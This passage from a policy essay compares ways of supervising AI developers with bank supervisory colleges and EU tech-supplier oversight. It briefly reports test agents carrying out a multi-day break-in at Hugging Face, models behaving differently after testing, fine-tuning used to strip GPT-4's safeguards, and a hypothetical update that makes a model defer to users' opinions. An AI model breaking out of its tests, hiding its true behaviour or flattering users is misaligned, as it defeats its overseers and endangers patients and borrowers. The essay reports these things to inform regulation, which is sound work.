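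The team's proposals go to a Supervisory Board, on which every participating country has a seat alongside a chair, a vice-chair and four representatives of the ECB. The board drafts the decision, which takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council, which includes the governors of the national central banks, objects within a short period. National supervisors therefore help make each decision, but none has a veto.

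When governments negotiated the plan in 2012, the German chancellor Angela Merkel doubted that the ECB could monitor 6,000 banks. Olli Rehn, a vice-president of the European Commission, replied that national authorities would continue to monitor most of them. This division suits AI fairly well because there are few frontier developers and very many deployers. A joint team for a developer could combine the central regulator's model experts with staff on loan from banking and medical authorities, who would know what to test for.

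It would be much harder to persuade governments to accept one decision-maker. Euro area countries agreed to one during a debt crisis, when their leaders made ECB supervision a condition for using the common rescue fund to put capital directly into banks. No government is offering anything similar to countries that give up their power over AI. Even in the euro area, national authorities handle consumer protection and most work against money laundering. And a euro area bank with subsidiaries in Poland or the United States still needs a supervisory college, with the ECB as its home supervisor.

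### How the EU oversees technology suppliers to finance

The nearest thing to a college for technology companies comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the outside suppliers those firms depend on. Like the British regime for critical third parties, its main purpose is to keep services running safely. Three European Supervisory Authorities share oversight of the most important suppliers: the EBA, its counterpart for insurance and pensions, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

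Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the three authorities used these to identify the most important suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as a mix of large cloud providers, data centre and network companies, and financial technology specialists.

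The lead overseer for each designated supplier is whichever of the three authorities supervises the largest share of the supplier's customers, measured by assets. If banks hold most of those assets, the EBA leads. A joint examination team helps the lead overseer, with members from the European authorities and from the national authorities whose firms use the supplier. The supplier therefore deals with one lead overseer, while people who know its customers help examine it.

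The lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections, and fine a supplier that obstructs them up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. But the overseer can only recommend that the supplier fix the problems it finds, not order it to. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendations or explain why not. If it refuses, national authorities can in the last resort make the financial firms they supervise stop using the service. This threat is powerful against a small supplier but less convincing against a cloud provider that hundreds of banks could not replace for years.

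Foreign ownership also makes supervision harder. The list includes some EU subsidiaries, but Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over American cloud providers could still be limited. DORA addresses this by requiring a designated supplier from outside the EU to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. If it doesn't, EU financial firms may not use it. Officials can then address their demands to the subsidiary, even for information that the group stores elsewhere.

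### The agreement between Britain and the EU

In January 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities and the UK financial authorities agreed to cooperate because they oversee some of the same suppliers. Under their *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination*, each side will use its "best endeavours" to pass on important information about a supplier that both have designated. If only one side has designated the supplier, they may share information but promise much less. They will warn each other about emergencies and report any finding that a jointly designated supplier has broken the rules. The UK authorities will also try to give notice before they make financial firms suspend such a supplier's service.

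EU officials who want to inspect a supplier's premises in Britain need the supplier's consent, and the British authorities must not object. The officials should normally give six weeks' notice, or three in urgent cases. If the British authorities do not respond within 15 business days, the EU side may treat their silence as agreement. These terms are not legally binding, and either side can refuse to cooperate if the request would break its own law, impose an undue burden or conflict with the public interest.

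Before signing even this modest agreement, the European authorities had to confirm that British secrecy rules were equivalent to the EU's, according to the EBA's *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Muvija M and Young (2026) noted in *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* that Britain had not yet designated any supplier. By December the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were on both the British and EU lists.

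Specialist AI developers were on neither list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the EU's 19 designated suppliers. Officials at a Paris conference on 2 December said such developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in coming under the framework. They may prefer dealing with one overseer to answering each bank's questions separately, and designation could also reassure customers.

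The European Commission also oversees one of OpenAI's products under another law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act. The chatbot's search function is now subject to duties that include risk assessments and independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). If DORA is also applied to OpenAI, the company will have European overseers for its models, its search function and its services to banks, and they would have good reason to meet regularly.

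### A college for one AI developer

Nguyen and colleagues want the proposed American standards body to reserve seats for allied governments. They expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by the industry judge international standards. But they do not specify what information those governments would see or whether they would vote. A supervisory college for a single American developer could settle both questions with arrangements that financial supervisors already use.

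An American federal supervisor would be the natural leader if Congress created one with sufficient powers. Until then, the AI Office is the best candidate because it already has legal powers to examine models, although it would lead as a host supervisor. The core could have six members: the American supervisor, the AI Office, one authority each for finance and medicine, and one authority from each of two other countries where the model is especially important. Six members form 15 pairs, whereas the EU's 81 banking, medical and transport authorities would form 3,240 among themselves if they all joined directly.

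Other authorities would belong to the universal college. Membership should follow a fixed rule, as it does in the EU, so that the lead authority cannot exclude its critics. A country's authorities could qualify, for example, if the model is used for more than 2% of the country's emergency patients or new bank loans. The figure is arbitrary, but it would admit a small country that relies heavily on the model and brings the developer hardly any revenue.

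| Member | What it reports to the college | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority | Planned updates, test results, known weaknesses and serious incidents in any country | Whether the developer must test, correct or withdraw the model |
| Sectoral authority | Important products that run on the model, and their error rates, measured in an agreed way | What firms in its field must test, and whether they may use a tool |
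| National authority | Local incidents and complaints, including those about chatbots | Emergency restrictions in its territory |

Annual meetings would be far too infrequent, so the core could hold a call every two weeks to discuss coming updates, compare odd results and divide up tests. The lead would normally announce an update 14 days in advance, though an urgent security fix could go out at once. Any member that learned of a serious incident would tell the core within 72 hours. Dividing up tests would also ease a shortage of expertise that even the Commission feels. Its officials worry that technical oversight of new frontier models is becoming harder, according to Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026).

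Secrecy would be a more serious obstacle than in banking, because tests of a frontier model may reveal how to attack a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for their body: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A college could give the universal members the ratings and the core the confidential findings, while the home government kept the classified details. Hosts would lose less than this suggests, because a medical authority needs to know that the model tends to agree with nurses, but not whether it can help to design a weapon.

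When members disagreed, the EU's two rules for banks would be a sensible starting point. The lead would decide questions about the shared model after hearing the others, and each remaining authority would decide about uses in its own field. Some disputes would involve both the model and its uses. For example, the lead might want to retire an old version because hackers can manipulate it, while French hospitals still depend on it. The members could have seven days to find a solution, after which the lead would decide but would have to give the hospitals time to switch. Without a mediator above the members, the main checks on the lead would be its duty to explain its refusals in writing to the whole college and each host's freedom to restrict the model at home.

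One objection is that when authorities share responsibility, it is easy for none of them to be held accountable. After a disaster, the lead could blame the medical authority for missing the harm, and the medical authority could blame the lead for approving the update. Assigning each decision to a named authority reduces this danger but does not remove it, since a host that receives reassuring reports from the lead may stop running its own tests. The college would also depend heavily on the American government's willingness to share information about a company it may regard as a strategic asset.

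### The invented example with a college

Two weeks before the faulty update, the lead authority tells the college that the developer has retrained the model to be more pleasant in conversation. The developer's tests for hacking and biological abilities show nothing unusual. The German banking supervisor asks the bank to use old loan applications to test whether a loan officer's remark sways the new version, and French officials ask the software company to run the same test with nurses' guesses. In both tests, the model shifts towards the user's opinion.

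Either result alone could look like a flaw in one company's product. Together they suggest that the fault is in the model, so the lead authority tells the developer to hold the update back from all three products. The tests that a bank and a medical software company ran therefore protect chatbot users from the fault too.

If nobody thinks of these tests, the developer releases the update and the college has to find the problem from its effects. The AI Office reports complaints about the chatbot, and the German supervisor reports a rise in loan approvals that began in the same week. Once the lead authority sees that both began when the update was released, the developer can restore the old version everywhere within days, including at the French hospital, which still attributes its problems to a staff shortage.

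The French patients would be less protected if the American lead authority considered excessive agreement a matter of style and refused to act. Germany could still make its bank switch off the loan assistant. France could do the same with the triage tool, but only if its officials knew about the German results and knew that the tool used the same model.

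## Where the risk arises, in the model or in its use

People who want a lead supervisor for developers tend to think the danger lies in the model, while those who want sectoral authorities to lead tend to think it lies in how organisations use the model. Both can be right about different harms. When dividing the work between authorities, it helps to ask who could have prevented a given harm, because an authority achieves little by ordering a company to prevent something it cannot control.

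### Sorting harms by who can prevent them

In practice, some harms can be prevented only by the developer. A hospital that buys a model for triage is unlikely to notice if the model gives a novice usable help with making a nerve agent, or if it behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, and the hospital cannot retrain it. Such harm can also occur before deployment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a multi-day break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

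Other harms depend mainly on the deployer. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, describe a high school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They consider the error ordinary and blame the severity of the harm on the school's procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. A better detector would help only up to a point. If 50,000 students each carry a bag past a camera every day, a detector that wrongly flags one bag in 100,000 still raises a false alarm every other day on average.

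Some failures depend on both the model and the place where people use it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office, where it lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better there. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An inspector who had watched only the second trial at Anthropic would probably have approved the system.

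| Harm | Who could best prevent it | What others could do |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a weapon | Developer, by testing and retraining before release | A cloud host could block some requests |
| An agent escapes from the developer's own tests | Developer | The target could improve its security |
| Armed police respond to a false alarm | School, by having someone check the alarm | The detector's maker could reduce false alarms |
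| A bank refuses loans without being able to explain why | Bank, by choosing a more suitable tool | The developer could warn against this use |
| An update breaks a triage tool that had passed its tests | Developer and software company together | The hospital could switch the tool off |

The last row is the hardest to assign to one authority. The developer cannot test every product other companies have built on its model, and a rule requiring it to announce updates prevents little unless another rule requires the software company to test them.

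### When another company modifies the model

A company that adapts a model can also create a danger that was not there when the developer tested it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews the technical evidence, much of which concerns fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards cheaply while leaving most of its abilities intact. In one experiment, they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, getting past the checks meant to prevent this.

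Researchers have also found that fine-tuning models on harmless, widely used data could weaken their safeguards by accident. A software company that trains a model on thousands of routine triage notes might weaken its safeguards this way, and would have no obvious reason to check whether the model still refuses to help with weapons.

Modification can also add abilities. A 2023 study that Williams and colleagues cite looked at techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and measured how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in computation, and many matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures may not hold for current models. If they do, a model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold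 in the Californian and New York laws, could after a twentyfold gain perform some tasks as well as a model trained with twice the threshold.

These experiments show that modifying a model can be dangerous, but not how often it causes harm. Williams and colleagues found verified real-world cases "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm, and that news reports usually focus on the misuse rather than on whether anyone had altered the model.

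They consider three policies: regulating the companies that modify models, making the original developers limit dangerous modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. They expect that the original developers will have to be regulated, and would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. One reason is the number of organisations involved. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. No regulator could inspect them all, but a developer or host that runs the fine-tuning service can screen the training data and test the result.

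This argument is weaker when a developer has published a model's weights, because other companies can then fine-tune their own copies. A central model regulator would therefore have most of its influence over an open model before release, and would depend on other authorities afterward.

### The boundary between model and system

If one authority is responsible for models and others for finished products, the law needs a clear line between the two. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) looks for one in a review that screened 896 academic papers and covered more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The review found about twice as many definitions of an AI system as of an AI model, and many were vague about the boundary between the two.

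Under one proposal, a model consists of its trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects everything. A small add-on produced by fine-tuning is part of the model because it contains trained parameters. Standing instructions and a database that the model can search are part of the system. Filters are harder to classify because some also contain trained parameters.

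A Chinese criminal case depended on this distinction. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's model and argued that its ability to write sexual text came from that model. The court looked instead at how they had changed the standing instructions and configured the safety limits, and concluded that they intended the app to produce such text. Sun and colleagues reach the same result with their definitions. The case was fairly easy, though, because the app's developers wanted the behaviour that led to their conviction.

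Responsibility for the hypothetical triage tool's errors would be harder to assign. Suppose the software company had given the model a standing instruction to respect the nurse's judgement. An investigator could run the same emergency cases through the old and new models, each with and without that instruction. If the old model with the instruction and the new model without it each wrongly lower 2% of urgency scores, but the new model with the instruction wrongly lowers 15%, then neither company's work explains the fault by itself.

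Even a perfect definition would not determine who should act. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models should consider safeguards such as filters, although the proposed definitions usually treat a filter as part of the system, not the model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act assumes products with clear limits, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for each company, all of which are less certain with agents. If an agent can find and use new tools by itself, what it can do may change after deployment even if nobody changes the model. This uncertainty is one reason to regulate the developer as a company and not only its models.

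### Wirecard and the definition of a financial group

Whether a regulator supervises a whole group or only part of it can depend on a definition, as it did with the German company Wirecard. Wirecard processed card payments for online shops and owned a bank, which BaFin, the German financial regulator, supervised. The whole group would have come under consolidated supervision if the parent had been a "financial holding company", which under EU law meant roughly that its subsidiaries were mainly banks or other financial firms. In 2017 BaFin and the German central bank concluded that the parent was not one, and BaFin treated it as a technology company, so the group never came under consolidated supervision.

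The fraud was largely outside the bank. Wirecard claimed that partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines processed payments on its behalf, and that the proceeds sat in trust accounts. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of this money probably did not exist. Three days later it filed for insolvency, but the bank did not. However well BaFin supervised the bank, it had no authority, as a bank supervisor, over the business that Wirecard had invented.

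Group supervision might not have exposed the fraud, since Wirecard's auditors had approved its accounts for years. BaFin also had some powers over Wirecard as a listed company. After newspapers reported suspicious accounting in early 2019, BaFin banned investors from making new bets against the shares for two months. It also asked a small private panel to examine the accounts, but the panel had not finished when Wirecard collapsed. Without group supervision, though, no banking supervisor had the job of asking whether the foreign business was real.

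The EU changed its definition of a financial holding company in 2024. A parent can now qualify if financial subsidiaries account for more than half of the group's equity, assets, revenue or staff, and supervisors can consider other relevant indicators. AI law could also miss companies because of how it defines who is covered. If a central regulator covered only companies that train very large models, it would miss a company that trained none but combined several smaller models into a dangerous agent. A sectoral authority might miss the same company because its agent was not a medical, financial or transport product.

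### How a weak rule for deployers can lower safety

Even when both the developer and the deployer can make a product safer, a rule for one may change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this as a game between two companies in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. One company develops a general-purpose model, and the other, a "domain specialist", adapts it for a particular use, like the company behind the triage tool.

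A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. Either can walk away, and then neither earns anything. The developer decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist then decides how much safety to add. Because the developer moves first, it can work out how the specialist will respond.

In a simple version, each point of safety in the finished product brings in €1 million, which the companies split equally. Safety becomes steadily more expensive to add: a company that adds 10 points pays €1 million, one that adds 20 pays €4 million, and one that adds 40 pays €16 million. (The cost in millions is the number of points squared, divided by 100.)

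With no regulation, each company adds 25 points. It stops there because one more point would cost slightly more than the €500,000 it would receive. The product reaches 50 points and earns €50 million. Each company gets €25 million, spends €6.25 million on safety and keeps €18.75 million.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to have at least 40 points and sets no rule for the developer. The product's safety then falls from 50 points to 40, because the developer can do nothing about safety and rely on the law to make the specialist reach 40. The specialist pays €16 million to do so, receives €20 million and keeps €4 million, which is still better than walking away. The developer also receives €20 million and has no costs, so it earns more than the €18.75 million it made before.

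Without the rule, the developer could not have profited from doing nothing. The specialist would have stopped at 25 points, and the developer would have received only €12.5 million.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | €18.75 million | €18.75 million |
| 40 from the specialist | 0 | 40 | €20 million | €4 million |
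| 60 from the specialist | About 5 | 60 | About €30 million | Nothing |
| 50 from the developer | 50 | 75 | €12.5 million | €31.25 million |
| 50 from the developer and 100 from the specialist | 50 | 100 | €25 million | €25 million |

The problem is a weak rule for the specialist, since a minimum of 60 does raise safety, although it leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules for both companies can do better. In the last row, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both companies earn more. They need the law to reach this result because a promise alone would not be credible. Once the developer had added its 50 points, the specialist would earn more by adding 25 than by adding 50.

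Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, some weak rule that applies only to the specialist will reduce safety, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety. Rules reduced safety there too when the minimum for the specialist was just below the level the companies would have reached without a rule.

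The result is theoretical and uses no data on real companies. The paper treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, but the software company behind a triage tool cannot make up for everything a developer neglects. It also assumes that safer products earn more. If hospitals cannot tell which tool is safer, the companies will do less safety work without regulation, and a modest rule is more likely to help. A developer with thousands of customers in unregulated fields also has little reason to cut its safety work because of one rule for hospitals.

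Even so, the game weakens the case for starting with light rules for deployers and leaving developers for later. Separate regulators could set the two minimums, with a medical authority covering deployers and a central model regulator covering developers. But each would have to consider the other's rules, because a minimum for deployers that helps when the developer also has duties can do harm when the developer has none.

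### AIG's losses in two parts of one group

AIG, a huge American insurance group, had supervisors at both levels before 2008. State regulators oversaw its American insurance companies, much as under functional regulation. Because AIG also owned a small savings bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, supervised the parent company and the group as a whole.

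One set of losses came from AIG Financial Products, a unit that worked mainly from Connecticut and London. It sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if an investment fails. Most of its losses came from swaps on nearly $80 billion of complicated investments, many of them built from risky mortgages. AIG had to hand over cash as security if the investments lost value or if its own credit rating fell, so it could run out of money long before most of the investments failed. An insurance company that sold similar protection would have needed reserves, but federal law left these swaps almost unregulated.

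State regulators had no authority over this unit. The OTS had that authority as the group's supervisor, but it understood the danger far too late. Its acting director told Congress in 2009 that the agency should have made AIG stop selling the swaps before the end of 2005. A former director told the official inquiry into the crisis that in September 2008 he still had no idea how large AIG's obligations under the swaps were.

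The other losses began in the life insurance companies, which owned large amounts of bonds. AIG lent these bonds to banks and brokers in return for cash, which it had to repay when the borrowers returned the bonds. Insurers commonly do this and keep the cash in safe, short-term investments, but AIG managed the cash centrally and put most of it into mortgage securities. When borrowers wanted their cash back in 2008, AIG could sell those securities only at a loss, and the losses eventually came to more than $20 billion.

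Here the state regulators did have power, because the bonds belonged to insurers they supervised. They had begun to press AIG to shrink the programme before the crisis, but tens of billions of dollars were still outstanding in September 2008. A regulator looking at one insurer could see only a common practice, because the unusual risk came from how a central unit used all the insurers' cash. The OTS supervised the group that included this unit, but it largely left insurance matters to the states.

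Both problems required cash at the same time. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. State regulators have emphasised the swaps, which were outside their authority. That emphasis is fair but incomplete, because AIG also had to put billions of dollars into its life insurers to cover the losses from lending bonds.

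AIG is therefore weak evidence for leaving all oversight to either level. Only the OTS among AIG's supervisors could have stopped the swaps, much as only an authority over the developer could deal with a model's dangerous ability before release. Either the OTS or the states could have limited the investments behind the bond lending. Those investments resemble the faulty update in the hypothetical example, because a central decision changed the risks of many businesses whose own regulators thought they understood those risks.

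### What would settle the question

Two recent studies of AI incidents seem to disagree about whether harm usually starts in the model or in its use. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. Leaving out seven unusual cases, it traced 1,107 incidents (58%) to what the AI system could or could not do, 472 to people's interaction with the system, and 315 to its wider effects on society.

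Jiao and colleagues examined 1,331 incidents involving children and attributed only 196, or 15%, to the model's behaviour. They attributed 779 to human, organisational or other problems with deployment, 297 to misuse and 59 to the handling of private data.

Both studies used the same three public databases, so their results differ mainly because the researchers selected different incidents and asked different questions about them. Allmendinger and colleagues included only companies that file reports with the SEC, such as Tesla and Alphabet, and left out private developers such as OpenAI. Their largest category concerns the whole AI system, which may include much more than a model. Jiao and colleagues recorded one main failure per incident, the one closest to the harm, which tends to attribute the failure to the last organisation in the chain. Their deployment category includes 146 cases of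 overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, although a developer can often change the design of its own chatbot. They call these results provisional because their coders agreed only moderately about the type of failure.

Neither study has much information about foundation models inside other companies' products. When Allmendinger and colleagues also counted suppliers of components such as general-purpose models, they could add only 53 incidents. These suppliers may rarely contribute to harm, but it seems at least as likely that news reports often don't mention whose model was inside the product.

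Better records would list everyone who could have prevented the harm, and what each of them would have needed to know and do. A database that allows only one cause per incident can make the case for sectoral leadership look stronger than it is. Suppose it assigns 70 of 100 serious incidents to deployers and 30 to developers. If developers could also have prevented 50 of the 70, a good supervisor of developers might have helped in 80 of the 100 cases.

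Parts of such a record already exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates choices made in designing and developing an agent from the circumstances of its use, such as the tools available to it. METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehavior and investigate how training and deployment conditions produced the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need access to both the developer and the deployer, since each has a reason to blame the other.

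If developers alone could have prevented most of the serious harm, the case for a lead supervisor would be much stronger. If deployers could have prevented most of it with the information they had, sectoral authorities should lead. If many incidents needed action from both, that would favour shared supervision. A count of incidents would have to give more weight to worse harms, because a thousand mistaken loan refusals and one engineered epidemic are not comparable. It would also miss dangers that have not yet caused harm, so regulators will have to rely on tests of the models for those.

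## Whether information reaches the authority that needs it

Every way of dividing oversight assumes that whoever notices a fault will tell whoever can act on it. In the invented example, a report would have to pass from the hospital to the software company, then to the developer, then to the AI Office, and finally to the German banking supervisor. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the German supervisor hears about the fault in only 41% of cases. The share may be even lower, because some of the senders have reasons to keep quiet.

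### Why supervisors hold back

Secrecy laws generally let bank supervisors share a bank's confidential information only with certain bodies and for certain purposes. A supervisor who finds a flaw in a model while reading a bank's files may have no legal way to warn a hospital regulator. The Basel Committee advises members of a supervisory college to share what the law allows even without a confidentiality agreement. It also suggests inviting insurance or securities supervisors to some meetings if they would help. An AI college would need a much wider exception to secrecy laws, since medical and banking authorities rarely have reason to exchange confidential information.

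Supervisors also fear leaks, since news that a bank is in trouble can start a run. The supervisor who shared the information will get the blame for a leak, while the harm from saying nothing may fall mostly on people in another country.

Even if the law allows sharing and nobody leaks, a supervisor may slant a report because its interests differ from the recipient's. In *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, Holthausen and Rønde model two national supervisors of one multinational bank, each caring only about its own country. The supervisors communicate by "cheap talk", the game-theory term for messages that don't in themselves make the sender better or worse off and that the recipient cannot verify.

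A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. A bank's foreign business has a health score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Only the host supervisor sees the score, but the home supervisor decides whether to close the bank. The home supervisor wants to close it if the score is below 60, because its deposit insurance would pay for a failure. The host supervisor would close it only below 40, because it worries about local firms losing their credit.

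If the score is 50 and the host reports it honestly, the home supervisor will close a bank that the host wants to keep open. The host therefore reports only that the bank is "sound" (above 40) or "weak" (below 40). The home supervisor knows what the host is doing, but its best choice is still to act on the report, because banks that the host calls sound have an average score of 70. As a result, banks that score between 40 and 60 stay open, although the home supervisor would have closed them if it had known their scores. This happens in one case out of five.

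Now suppose the host would close the bank only below 10. A report of "sound" then covers everything from 10 to 100, with an average of 55, so the home supervisor closes the bank whatever the host reports. Two times out of five, it closes a bank that it would have wanted to keep open.

Holthausen and Rønde prove that the supervisors cannot always make the best decision unless the two countries' interests coincide exactly, and that they do better the closer those interests are. The bank can also exploit the disagreement by choosing where to invest. In a later version of the paper, Holthausen and Rønde find that giving the decision to a supranational supervisor can help, even if that supervisor has no information of its own.

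In the same example, a supervisor that gave both countries equal weight would want to close the bank if its score were below 35, halfway between 10 and 60. It could rely on the word "sound", because banks described that way score 55 on average, well above 35. By the joint standard, it would wrongly leave the bank open in 25% of cases, when the score is between 10 and 35. The home supervisor, which closes every bank, would be wrong in 65%.

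Real supervisors can often check what they are told, for instance by inspecting a foreign branch, and those who work together for years have reputations to protect. Inspections and reputations should both make reports more honest than the model predicts. Still, a legal duty to report will not solve the problem the model describes. An American authority could sincerely tell the AI Office that an update is "safe for release" while accepting more risk to French patients than France would.

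### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, bought Finland's Sampo Bank in 2007 and acquired a small Estonian bank with it. In 2008 it turned the Estonian bank into a branch. The Danish supervisor was responsible for Danske's solvency and for how its managers ran the whole bank, including the branch. Under EU law, the Estonian supervisor was responsible for checking the branch's controls against money laundering.

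The branch did much of its business with customers based outside Estonia, many of them companies with links to Russia and other former Soviet countries. About €200 billion passed through these customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015, according to an investigation that Danske commissioned from a law firm and published in September 2018. The investigators expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious, though they did not conclude that all of the money was criminal. In 2011 the branch held about 0.5% of the group's assets but earned 11% of the group's profit before tax.

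In 2007 the Estonian supervisor inspected Danske's Estonian bank and criticised its controls. The same year, Russia's central bank wrote to the Danish supervisor about possible tax evasion and money laundering through the Estonian bank, which it estimated at billions of roubles a month. When the Danish supervisor asked Danske about this, Danske reassured it. Danske then dropped a plan to move its Baltic business onto the group's computer system because the move would cost too much. The Estonian branch kept its own system, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian, so head office in Copenhagen could not easily see what the branch's customers were doing.

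In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the trading business at Danske's Estonian branch, reported his suspicions to executives in Copenhagen. The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch in 2014, found serious failings and ordered changes in 2015. Danske had closed the foreign customers' accounts by early 2016. In 2018 the Danish supervisor reprimanded Danske, partly for not correcting misleading information it had given both supervisors in 2012 and 2013. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States and agreed to pay about $2 billion.

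Once the scandal was public, the Danish supervisor stressed that Estonia had been responsible for supervising the branch's money-laundering controls, while the Estonian supervisor stressed that Denmark had been responsible for supervising Danske's governance. Both were legally correct, but neither was responsible for combining the evidence from the Russian warning, the Estonian inspections and the branch's strange profits.

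The EBA opened a formal investigation in February 2019 into whether the two supervisors had broken EU law. In April its board rejected a draft recommendation that would have found a breach, and the EBA closed the case. The board's voting members are national supervisors, who might face such a finding themselves. A body like this can help supervisors share information, but it is poorly placed to punish them for not sharing it.

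Danske does not fit Holthausen and Rønde's model perfectly, because the host supervisor was more active than the home supervisor and the bank misled both. But the incentives were similar, since the profits went to a Danish bank and much of the harm occurred in the countries the money came from. The case also shows the risk of measuring importance by size, because a college that chose its members by their share of the group's assets would have had little reason to include Estonia.

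### How well supervisory colleges share information

The Basel Committee reviewed the work of supervisory colleges in 2015 and 2017. Both reviews described progress but listed legal limits on sharing confidential information among the remaining obstacles. The reviews relied heavily on what supervisors reported about their own colleges. They are therefore weak evidence of whether information reaches the supervisors who need it, because a host supervisor who never received a warning does not know that it is missing.

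After Danske, the EU required separate colleges for supervisors of money-laundering controls. National authorities had set up more than 200 of them by the end of 2021. The EBA found that the colleges had made progress but many were not yet fully effective, and it wanted their members to share information more fully and promptly.

EU lawmakers evidently thought colleges were not enough, and created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which began work in Frankfurt in 2025. It is due to supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial groups directly from 2028, while national authorities continue to supervise the rest. The new authority can collect information from the groups it supervises directly, instead of waiting for national authorities to pass it on.

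### What developers must report under EU law

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. Developers must also keep fuller technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from these duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers must keep the documentation up to date, but the Act sets no notice period for changes to a model.

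Other duties concern serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights.

| Who reports | To whom | Usual time limit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | Yes |
| Organisation that uses a high-risk system | The system's maker, then the national authority | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
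| Maker of a high-risk system | National authority where the incident happened | 15 days, or less for the worst incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |

For medical devices and some financial systems, existing sectoral rules largely replace the last of these duties, so reports about a triage tool would go mainly to medical authorities. Banks report major technology incidents to their own supervisors, often within a day. Each route makes sense by itself, but nothing in them ensures that a hospital's report reaches a banking supervisor.

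The Act also does not generally oblige the software company to tell the developer that the model may be at fault. Under the code of practice, developers should make it easy for such companies to report this, and the AI Office has opened its own channel, but a company that blames its own software will use neither. The German bank may have nothing to report, because approving slightly too many loans is probably not a serious incident under the Act, although it would have been a valuable clue to the hospital's problem.

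Reports can also stall inside a developer. The procedures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separate detecting and triaging an incident from investigating it and from reporting it to outsiders. If the staff who read complaints do not recognise a pattern, the legal deadline for reporting will not start.

Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to widen the gaps between what developers, system makers and deployers know. They argue that duties that rely on one company's disclosures do not adequately address responsibility spread across several, and that dividing enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action. Requiring more reports would not necessarily help, because the sender has to know which facts matter to the recipient, and a developer that has never worked with a hospital often will not.

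### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

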